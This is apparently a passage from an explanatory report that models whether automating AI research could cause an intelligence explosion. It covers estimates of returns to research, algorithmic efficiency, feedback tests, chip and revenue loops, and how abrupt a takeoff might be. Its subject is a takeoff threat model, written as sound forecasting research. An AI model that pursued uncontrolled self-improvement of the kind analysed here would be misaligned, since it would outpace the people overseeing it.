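SAT solving is the only field whose estimated range lies entirely above 1, and it is the least relevant to modern AI. Chess, the best-measured field, has a central estimate below 1, though Erdil and colleagues cannot rule out a value above 1.

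Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later repeated the exercise for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models have the highest central estimate and the only range entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38.

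Counting papers is a poor measure of research effort inside a company. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the growth of staff and of chips, weighting each by its share of research spending. Both have grown about threefold a year and, by a common estimate, so has algorithmic efficiency, which makes *r* almost exactly 1. Ho and Whitfill got just under 1 from a similar calculation using OpenAI's staff and spending.

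A value calculated this way is the combined return to labour and chips. If the supply of chips stops growing and labour has an exponent of one third, as in the earlier illustration of compute limits, only a third of that return remains. Ho and Whitfill apply the same correction to their estimates from paper counts, which brings all of them below 1.

Eth and Davidson rely mostly on the figures of Erdil and colleagues. They argue that *r* should be adjusted upwards because these figures leave out gains in AI's capabilities, as distinct from its efficiency, and downwards because compute is scarce. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note, gives Eth and Davidson's range as 0.5 to 2 after adjusting for compute. It also cites a central estimate of 1.2 by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The note concludes that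 *r* for software is around 1, perhaps slightly higher, and that there is about a 50 per cent chance that better software alone would keep progress accelerating, leaving aside human limits such as regulation.

Most of the central values are above 1, but the estimates are not independent. Ho worked on both sets of estimates based on paper counts, which use much the same method, and Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues.

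### How fast efficiency is improving

Even with a perfect measure of research effort, *r* would be uncertain because nobody knows how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of the yearly gain that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The table shows the *r* that each estimate would imply if growth were steady and research effort tripled or doubled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* if effort triples yearly | *r* if effort doubles yearly |
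|---|---|---|---|
| Main stage of training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Main stage of training, frontier-size models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Main stage of training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The lower ones cover only the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out later stages such as training models to reason. The two lowest come from Gundlach and colleagues, whose results suggest that there may be no single rate of algorithmic progress.

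The estimates also differ because efficiency is measured as a residual. Researchers measure how much better models have become, subtract the improvement expected from the growth in training compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Economists measure productivity the same way. Any error in the compute figures ends up in the efficiency estimate. If a company trained a model with twice as much compute as outsiders assume, they will overestimate the efficiency of its algorithms by a factor of two. This problem has got worse because there is little public data on the training compute of models released since 2024.

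The estimated rate of progress also depends on the task. Forethought lists studies in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months for image recognition, every four months for the board game Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, one study's best estimate is every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. That interval corresponds to a gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold each year.

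Finally, the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently models run, while nearly all estimates of *r* use how efficiently they are trained. One informal analysis found that the price of running a language model of given quality halved every 3.6 months from late 2021, although cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for some of the fall. Chan and colleagues cite price falls of between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Eth and Davidson choose a compromise between the training and running estimates, assuming that both kinds of efficiency double every six months, or quadruple every year, which is a reasonable guess but not a measurement.

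### How long a tenfold speed-up would take

If *r* is above 1, Jones's equation also gives the time it takes for progress to become ten times faster after full automation. The growth rate is a constant times *A*^(λ − β), so it rises by (λ − β) per cent for every one per cent rise in efficiency. Since efficiency itself grows at the rate *g*, the growth rate changes at the speed

d*g*/d*t* = (λ − β) × *g*²

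This is easiest to solve for 1/*g*, which falls by the same amount every year. If *g*₀ is the growth rate at the moment of full automation, then after *t* years

1/*g* = 1/*g*₀ − (λ − β) × *t*

Progress is ten times faster when 1/*g* has dropped to a tenth of its starting value, that is, when it has lost 0.9/*g*₀. Because λ equals β × *r*, the difference λ − β can be written as β × (*r* − 1), and the time needed is

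*t* = 0.9 / (β × (*r* − 1) × *g*₀)

Here *g*₀ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which efficiency grows each year, so it is 1.10 if efficiency triples every year. With *r* at 1.5 and β at 0.5, the tenfold speed-up takes 3.3 years. About four months later, the rate of progress in the formula becomes infinite.

Full automation would probably also speed up progress immediately, because the laboratory would have far more workers. If the pace triples, *g*₀ is 3.3 and a further tenfold speed-up takes only 1.1 years. Progress is then 30 times as fast as before automation, having passed ten times the old pace after about ten months.

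The result is very sensitive to *r*. With β at 0.5 and efficiency tripling every year at the start:

| *r* | Years to a tenfold speed-up | Years if automation first triples the pace | Gain in efficiency needed on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 16 | 5.5 | 10^20-fold |
| 1.2 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 10 billion-fold |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 10,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 170-fold |

If *r* is 1.2, the lowest of Ho and Whitfill's central values, algorithms would have to become ten billion times more efficient before progress sped up tenfold. That much improvement seems implausible on fixed hardware. A value slightly above 1 therefore makes progress accelerate in principle, but not enough for most people to call it an explosion.

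Progress can still be rapid for a while when *r* is below 1, if the initial jump is large. Eth and Davidson guess that efficiency might double every month or two just after full automation. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, and efficiency still rises roughly 30-fold in ten months. At the usual threefold gain per year, the same increase would take about three years.

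Chan and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress would be ten times faster about 1.5 years after full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They average Ho and Whitfill's central values across the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assume that the first doubling of efficiency after automation takes 4.5 months, as it does today. Each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that the effective workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, that the exponents stay constant, and that neither compute nor data limits progress. It is conservative in one respect, because it includes no initial jump in the research workforce, even though the same paper estimates that one developer's chips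 could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

Their *r* is about 1.39, lower than the 1.5 in the worked example, yet their speed-up arrives in less than half the time. Part of the difference comes from faster initial progress, with a doubling every 4.5 months, or more than sixfold growth a year. The rest is because the pace of acceleration depends on λ − β, not just on the ratio, and λ − β is 0.39 in their calculation but 0.25 in the worked example.

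That is a weak point in the projection, because the data constrain the ratio *r* much more tightly than the exponents λ and β. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues could place λ only between 0.29 and 6.02, and β between 0.22 and 4.05. A λ of 1.40 also implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than twice as fast. Estimates of *r* alone can't rule out a slower acceleration. If λ were 0.5 and *r* were still 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about 3.5 years from the same starting pace, and efficiency would have to improve about 15 million-fold, compared with about 370-fold in the calculation by Chan and colleagues.

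### How far to trust the method

One observation per field is too few to check whether Jones's equation fits that field. Some of the observations also rest on little evidence. The figure for SAT solvers, which gives the highest *r* in the first table, comes from a statement in a paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware since 1997. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

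More data doesn't always help to tell λ and β apart. The 66 yearly observations of US productivity are only about as informative as three for this purpose, because research and productivity rose together so closely. Erdil and colleagues could not even reject the possibility that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference to progress. Few people would believe that, but their reason would be common sense rather than the data. The chess result was clearer, with testing having a significant effect on progress, although improvements in the program may also have led developers to run more tests.

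Research effort is hard to count because ideas cross from one field to another. Many language models use residual connections (shortcuts between the layers of a network), which became popular through work on computer vision. A count of papers on language leaves out the people who developed residual connections. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out the academics whose research those companies use. If academic research has grown more slowly than the companies have, including it would lower the estimated growth rate of effort and raise the estimate of *r*.

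Rapid growth in compute probably biases the estimates upwards. Some past gains may have depended on ever larger training runs, and Chan and colleagues warn that *r* would then be lower on a fixed stock of chips.

A more basic worry is that all these estimates measure research done by people, but forecasters use them to predict what AI workers will achieve. Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI workers and chips into a single quantity of research effort, and explicitly assume that an extra unit has the same effect whatever it is made of. AI workers might be better than people at reading thousands of old experiments and worse at seeing that a whole approach is exhausted. If so, β could be different for them.

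Economists have tested Jones's equation mostly on economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, whereas the stock of AI workers could grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that infinite labour would bring infinite progress at once. In reality, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which extra effort counts for less the further it runs ahead of the current state of the art. This version is more realistic, but its extra parameter makes it even harder to estimate from poor data.

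### Efficiency as a stand-in for intelligence

The threshold of 1 depends on the assumption that doubling efficiency doubles the effective workforce. This is nearly true if better algorithms only make AI workers cheaper to run. If a laboratory uses its gains to train cleverer models instead, the effective workforce depends on how many ordinary workers each cleverer one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that it still grows in proportion to efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

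Suppose the effective workforce doubles *m* times when efficiency doubles. AI labour then grows as *A*^*m*, the growth rate varies with *A*^(*m*λ − β), and progress speeds up if *m* × *r* exceeds 1. An *r* of 0.8 would be enough if *m* were 1.5, but *r* would have to be above 2 if *m* were 0.5.

Eth and Davidson give reasons to think *m* is above 1. New abilities have done more to make AI useful than lower costs have, and developers usually prefer a better model to a cheaper one. Chan and colleagues add, much like Tadepalli, that perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace an outstanding one. But smarter models can also need a lot of computation to run. Forethought considers the possibility that the first systems to match human experts will need thousands of seconds of computation for each second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only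 a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would later reduce the computation needed. Nobody has a good estimate of *m*, and an error in it shifts the threshold as much as an equal proportional error in *r*.

### Why *r* will not stay constant

However high *r* is today, it must eventually fall below 1, because there is a limit to what any algorithm can do with a given set of chips. World population shows how this kind of feedback can last for centuries and then stop. According to Forethought, the population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, as more people farmed more land and found better ways to farm it. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, and few demographers expect the population to double again from its 2000 level of about six billion.

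For AI, the important unknown is how much efficiency can improve before *r* drops. In the worked example, where *r* is 1.5 and β is 0.5, efficiency must rise 10,000-fold for progress to become ten times as fast. If *r* instead falls to 1 once efficiency has risen 100-fold, progress becomes about three times as fast over two and a half years and then stays at that pace. A laboratory would see the same acceleration in both cases for those two and a half years, so it could not tell from its past growth rates which case it was in.

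## Testing whether the feedback sustains itself before full automation

The threshold of 1 for *r* applies to a laboratory that has handed all its research to AI. No laboratory has done that yet, but AI already does part of the work. The feedback could therefore start to sustain itself while laboratories still need people. Cunningham and colleagues devised a test that works at any stage of automation.

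### The product test

Suppose a laboratory keeps its staff and chips fixed and its algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. Its models get slightly more capable, the researchers who use them get slightly more done, and the extra research effort leads to further gains in efficiency. The acceleration sustains itself if

returns to research (*r*) × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

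Both responses are elasticities. Suppose that together they turn a 1 per cent gain in efficiency into 0.8 per cent more research effort. If *r* is 1, that extra effort eventually raises efficiency by another 0.8 per cent, less than the original 1 per cent, so the effect fades. If *r* is 1.5, it raises efficiency by 1.2 per cent, and progress speeds up.

After full automation, the two responses multiply to 1 if the AI workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, so only *r* matters. Before full automation they probably multiply to less than 1, because people and experiments still account for most of the research effort.

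### How strong the feedback is now

To apply the test, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI builds the index by combining results from more than 50 benchmarks on one scale, so that models remain comparable after older tests become too easy. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

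They set *r* at 1, the value they get from recent growth rates. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, based on how models' index scores rise with training compute. At that value, tripling a model's training compute adds about 7 points, and they assume that tripling its efficiency does the same. (Formally, capability is *e* raised to the index score, so one point adds 1 to its logarithm.)

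They have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculate the value it would need:

1 × response × 6.5 > 1, so response > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

Each point on the index must therefore add about 15 per cent to research effort. Anthropic would pass the test if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

For comparison, they take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear gain at the start, which fits METR's first trial. The response is then

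ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent a point, which makes the product 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56. To pass, research effort would have had to rise almost 12-fold over those 16 points. (The percentages are logarithmic, so they compound to slightly more than they seem to.) The scale of the index does not affect the product. If Epoch AI doubled every gap between models, the 6.5 would become 13 and the 9 per cent would become 4.5.

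A product of 0.56 is too low for self-sustaining acceleration, but the feedback can still make progress much faster. If the laboratory's staff and stock of chips keep growing at a steady rate, this kind of model implies that the feedback eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. If the laboratory then stopped hiring and buying chips, progress would slow down again.

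The result depends on both *r* and the uplift, so the table shows their product for several values of each. An *r* of 2.1 corresponds to the highest published estimate of algorithmic progress, a tenfold gain every year.

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 2-fold | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
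| 4-fold | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 1.18 |

Only the highest uplift combined with the highest *r* passes the test.

### Why 9 per cent may be too high or out of date

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because staff reported it themselves. A twofold gain, the top of the defensible range for technical workers in early 2026, would lower the response to about 4 per cent per point.

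The fourfold gain also covers only labour, while research effort includes experiments. If labour has an exponent of one third, a fourfold rise in labour increases research effort 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent for each of the 16 points. The two figures also come from different models, since staff reported the fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the response, without surveys. It treats a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary AI workers. Older research on trading training compute for inference compute implies that a one-point gain on the index is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more workers. If laboratories spend their budgets efficiently, multiplying this figure by the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers gives the response. Even at 30 per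 cent, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI workers to reach the threshold. At 15 per cent, spending the whole budget on them would fall just short.

No laboratory publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. This method therefore suggests that the feedback is weaker than the survey implies. Its weak point is the estimated value of a cleverer model, which comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and model generations. If no number of ordinary workers can replace an outstanding one, the true value could be much higher.

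The 9 per cent figure may be too low, mainly because it averages over more than a year in which AI became far more useful. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the uplift was 1.3-fold after the first eight points and fourfold after sixteen. The average would still be 9 per cent a point, but the average over the second half would be 14 per cent, almost at the threshold. The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal coding inference has also risen 100-fold, which suggests that the feedback is getting stronger.

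Better algorithms also help research by making AI cheaper to run, so a laboratory gets more AI labour from the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate loop that adds to the one driven by more capable models, so it could push a laboratory past the threshold even when that loop alone would not. They think it is weak at present because agents in METR's speedrun tests gained little more after spending a few thousand dollars.

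In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Based on the numbers, the feedback probably did not sustain itself over the period they cover, but the margin is too uncertain to say how long that will remain true.

### An explosion in which people never become unnecessary

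Research effort should respond more strongly to capability as AI takes over more tasks and supplies more of the research labour. A laboratory could therefore fail the product test today and pass it later without reaching full automation.

In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking, perhaps from 20 per cent to 10 and then 5, but never reaches zero. Progress can still accelerate indefinitely on a fixed stock of chips if capability (the share of tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute) improve fast enough.

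If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with ever fewer resources, but research still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. In that case, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and AI equivalent to another 1,000 can never do more than the work of 2,000 people, even if AI can do 99.9 per cent of the tasks.

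Tadepalli calculates separate returns to research effort for capability and for efficiency. The feedback sustains itself only if both exceed 1. The efficiency return is *r* applied to the cost of running models. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research labour about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms, 0.92/0.86, gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

The capability return is harder to estimate, because nobody has published a list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. He then uses the time people needed for METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

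These figures imply that better software cuts the human-only share by a little over two thirds each year. Each halving of that share raises the limit on total research output about sixfold, because extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others. Dividing the growth of this limit by the growth of research labour gives a capability return of 3.45.

The estimated returns are highly uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them. Only efficiency fell short in 37 per cent, only capability in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent.

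The 49 per cent is the share of simulations that explode when Tadepalli draws the inputs from ranges meant to span the published estimates. He says it should not be read as the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable choices of inputs would change it considerably, because the efficiency return, at 1.07, is so close to 1. His figure for efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates, one of which is less than a tenth of any of the others. Without that estimate, the return would be about 1.26. If research effort grows threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return is about 0.84.

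The capability return also rests on little data. Only 15 of the tasks used to estimate it took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, while a research project can take months. When Tadepalli includes tasks longer than one hour, he finds that each doubling of the horizon covers much less of the remaining work, and the capability return would fall to about 1.4.

The model leaves out limits on experimental compute, which could prevent some of the simulated explosions. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency on that task, and so excludes explosions that depend on superhuman judgement. The 49 per cent includes every simulation in which progress keeps accelerating, even if the acceleration is too slow to count as an intelligence explosion because the return is barely above 1.

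Tadepalli's more reliable finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. When he divides the simulations into fifths by how fast efficiency improves, 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth explode and none in the slowest do.

### Loops through chips and revenue

Both tests hold the number of chips fixed. Over several years, AI could also help design better chips, build more of them and earn the money to pay for them. Chan and colleagues point out that better chips already power the tools engineers use to design new chips.

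Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes explosions by how much of this work AI has to automate. Each type in the table includes the feedback loops of the types above it, so with each step down the table, progress is more likely to accelerate but the delays are longer.

| Type of explosion | What AI automates | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates |
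|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a new model, about three months | About 50% |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Bringing new designs into factories and making the chips, many months | About 75% |
| Full-stack | All of this, plus building and running chip factories | Building new factories, years | About 90% |

Forethought describes these probabilities as very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The main evidence for the chip loop is that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, compared with about one doubling of efficiency in software. AI that could do only the thinking would achieve fewer than five, because hardware research also needs laboratories and equipment. The argument for the full-stack explosion is that if robots can build everything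 needed to make robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much, unless raw materials run short.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such loops across the whole economy. Discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere leads to a finite-time singularity within six years.

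*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives an even lower threshold for automation spread evenly across the economy. If AI could do 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector, including research, growth would become explosive. At 8 per cent, long-run growth would only double. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

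The 13 per cent figure depends on a formula in which enough AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human labour. If work that only people can do becomes a bottleneck, each extra AI worker adds less than the last. Davidson and colleagues expect such bottlenecks but find that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, a condition much like Tadepalli's for capability. They add that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity. The 13 per cent figure is therefore useful mainly as evidence that several weak feedback loops can combine into a strong one.

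In the calibrated model by Cunningham and colleagues, for example, a company's revenue loop adds to its software loop, which had a strength of 0.56. Capability responds to training compute with the same elasticity of 6.5. If each point on the index also lets a company buy 7 per cent more training compute, the revenue loop adds 0.07 × 6.5 ≈ 0.46, which brings the total to just above 1.

Seven per cent is in line with recent revenue growth. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year and effective compute about 12-fold, which should add roughly 16 points to the index. That works out to about 7 per cent more revenue per point. But some of the growth came from customers learning to use models they already had, so the effect of better models alone is probably smaller. Companies also pay for most of their chips with investors' money, which investors could stop providing if expectations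 changed.

The wider economy shows little sign of such a loop so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. New data centres also face local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. The revenue loop may therefore matter a great deal over several years but is unlikely to cause a sudden change within months.

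### Acceleration confined to easily checked tasks

Faster progress in AI research might not bring faster progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so the feedback could sustain itself even if AI hardly improved at medicine or management.

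This could happen because improvements to an algorithm are often easy to check. A computer can quickly test whether new code runs faster or a proof is valid, so a laboratory can train a model on huge numbers of such problems. Judging a business strategy may take years, and people may still disagree about whether it worked. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration might solve old problems in mathematics and produce new materials through computational chemistry, while progress stayed slow in fields where results are harder to check.

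Growth in broad capability speeds up only if efficiency gains keep carrying over to it. Suppose efficiency grows by 10 per cent a month, and each 1 per cent adds 0.5 per cent to broad capability, which then grows by 5 per cent a month. If efficiency growth doubles to 20 per cent but each 1 per cent now adds only 0.2 per cent, broad capability grows by 4 per cent a month, so most users see slower improvement even though AI research has sped up.

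The division may also exist within AI research. According to results that Anthropic and OpenAI published with recent models, AI generally beats people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but solves few complex debugging problems. AI that kept making training more efficient could still fail to find the major breakthroughs that would let models learn well in unfamiliar settings.

The available measures are poorly suited to detecting this problem. Benchmarks need scorable answers, so the Epoch Capabilities Index could rise quickly during a purely narrow acceleration. METR's test tasks have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, and they average only 3.2 on METR's 16-point scale for task messiness. Tadepalli's capability return may therefore overstate how quickly AI is taking over the parts of research that are hard to define.

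Reed (2026) makes the stronger claim in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody can become good at solving problems without a source of problems, and that the only source is slow, difficult contact with the real world. If so, an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would not soon become generally superintelligent, because companies would first have to put it to work across the economy at great expense. He calls this a "sneaking suspicion".

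Reed's argument depends on whether many copies of an AI can gather experience at the same time. A million copies working for a million customers could learn a lot in a week about tasks that take an hour, but they could not find out in a week whether a drug prevents disease over ten years. Reed is therefore more convincing about fields with slow feedback than about office work in general.

A narrow acceleration could also spread. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI optimizing only for benchmark performance might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. AI might also help build better training environments for messy tasks. Either development could broaden the acceleration quite quickly, so slow progress outside software would not be strong evidence that progress there will remain slow.

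### The sceptical reading of current data

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to produce an explosion. He interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, although AI has improved a lot on many benchmarks.

The product test can also give a gap in Naam's range. If the survey's fourfold uplift is taken at face value, the feedback needs to be only 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself. But if labour has an exponent of one third, the gap rises to about 5 times, and if the true uplift is also only twofold, it rises to about 11 times. Naam's range is therefore reasonable, and more realistic than the 1.8 that comes from taking the survey literally.

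The best reply is that the feedback's strength is changing. If it doubled every year, the feedback would be 5 to 10 times stronger in about 2.3 to 3.3 years. Nobody has measured how fast it is growing, but its past weakness doesn't imply that it will stay weak. Tadepalli's model shows how the feedback could keep strengthening as people do a smaller share of the work.

Part of the gap may also come from assuming that *r* is 1. If *r* is 1.5, a gap of 5 shrinks to about 3.3. Feedback loops through chips and revenue could close some of the rest over a longer period. A sceptic can answer that agents quickly run out of easy improvements and that a shortage of experimental compute could weaken the feedback just as AI labour becomes plentiful. Naam's argument is strong evidence that an explosion had not begun by September 2026, but much weaker evidence against one beginning in 2028 or 2029.

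### Figures that only the laboratories have

The most useful missing figure may be the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers. If it is 10 per cent, and one index point is equivalent to 30 per cent more workers, each point raises research effort by about 3 per cent, far below the threshold. If the share is already 50 per cent, the feedback may be about to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to publish this share over time, together with spending on staff, data and experiments. They also want figures for total research spending, adjusted for changes in chip and labour prices, to better estimate how fast research effort is growing.

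To estimate *r*, economists need the training compute of AI models released since 2024. Tadepalli finds that learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether his economic model produces an explosion, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. His model requires the efficiency of running AI models, though, so laboratories would also have to report how much inference compute successive AI models use on the same task. Measuring training efficiency at several scales would help to check the figure of 6.5, which assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as more training compute does.

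Anthropic has some of the data that Tadepalli had to estimate indirectly. For its automation index, the company divided its AI research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each. It has published only the totals. With the ratings for each task, economists could see whether the human-only share is shrinking steadily or whether the same few tasks remain human-only every time.

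Laboratories could also measure the response of research effort directly, by comparing how much researchers get done with different models. If the models were only one point apart, chance could easily hide the difference between 9 and 15 per cent. With models five points apart, research effort should be about 2.2 times as high with the better model if the feedback is at the threshold, and about 1.5 times as high if the current estimate is right. The trial would have to measure the results of whole research projects, including the wait for experiments, because measuring coding speed alone would again overstate the effect.

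## Judging whether an explosion would be gradual or abrupt

Self-sustaining feedback could take decades to change the pace of AI progress much, while progress could initially jump by several years' worth in a single year even if the feedback is too weak to last. Two people who disagree about whether an explosion would be "abrupt" may therefore be describing different periods of the same progress curve.

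### Five features of the transition

In *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, a Forethought note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) imagine a graph of AI capabilities over time, with people driving progress at first and AI driving it later. They distinguish five features of the graph. The table gives Forethought's rough figures.

| Feature | What it describes | Rough figure |
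|---|---|---|
| Suddenness | How long the handover from people to AI takes | Months to decades |
| Initial speed-up | How much faster progress runs after the handover than before it | 2 to 20 times for software |
| Later acceleration | Whether progress keeps speeding up afterwards | About a 50 per cent chance for software alone |
| Peak rate | How fast progress could eventually get | About 100 times the recent pace |
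| Plateau | How far AI can improve before it reaches physical limits | About a 10^13-fold gain in effective compute from software |

Davidson and colleagues give two reasons to expect that the handover won't be extremely sudden. Every feedback loop has delays, such as the time it takes to train a new model. AI also takes over tasks gradually, and more slowly when the tasks are varied, take a long time or leave little data to learn from. AI research is easier to automate on all these counts than chip design or production. The work is entirely virtual, much of the relevant material is online, and the experts already work for the companies that want to automate it. If software then improved very quickly, AI could take over chip design and production suddenly too.

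The initial speed-up could be large because automation could quickly give a leading laboratory the equivalent of millions of software researchers, compared with the few hundred it had when Davidson and colleagues wrote. Experiments and training runs would still take time, which helps to explain why the estimates go no higher than about 20 times. Chip research would probably speed up less at first. People interviewed about chip design thought an AI working 100 times as fast as human designers might make hardware progress two to four times as fast.

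The peak rate and the plateau together determine how long the fastest phase could last. If effective compute has recently grown 12-fold a year, a 10^13-fold gain would take about 12 years at that pace, 14 months at ten times the pace and six weeks at 100 times. Forethought compares the whole gain to about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chip technology might add two more such jumps, and producing more chips might add another two to five.

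The plateau also rules out some of the slowest explosions. When *r* is 1.1, a tenfold speed-up requires a 10^20-fold gain in efficiency, which is far more than Forethought thinks software can deliver. But both limits are very uncertain. One reader responded to Forethought's peak of 100 times the recent pace by pointing out that AI research in Kokotajlo's scenario eventually runs a million times as fast.

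### How a smooth path can still be fast

If the pace of AI progress rose by 10 per cent every month, each month would feel much like the one before, and a graph of the pace would be a smooth curve. Yet after two years, progress would be almost ten times as fast as at the start. Those two years would produce roughly seven years' worth of advances at the original pace, and the next six months would produce more than six years' worth.

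*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same point using bacteria. If a colony doubles every hour, it takes a day or two to become visible and then only hours to cover the dish. The colony grows at a constant rate, but by the time anyone can see it, most of the time before it covers the dish has passed.

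A gradual handover could also change the world greatly, even if AI never became much better at improving itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They expect this even if growth in compute stops soon, efficiency gains slow down and there is no software feedback loop.

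How abrupt a curve looks also depends on its scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply the odds of winning against a given opponent by ten, so those odds have grown exponentially. As Ord says, neither description is obviously the right one.

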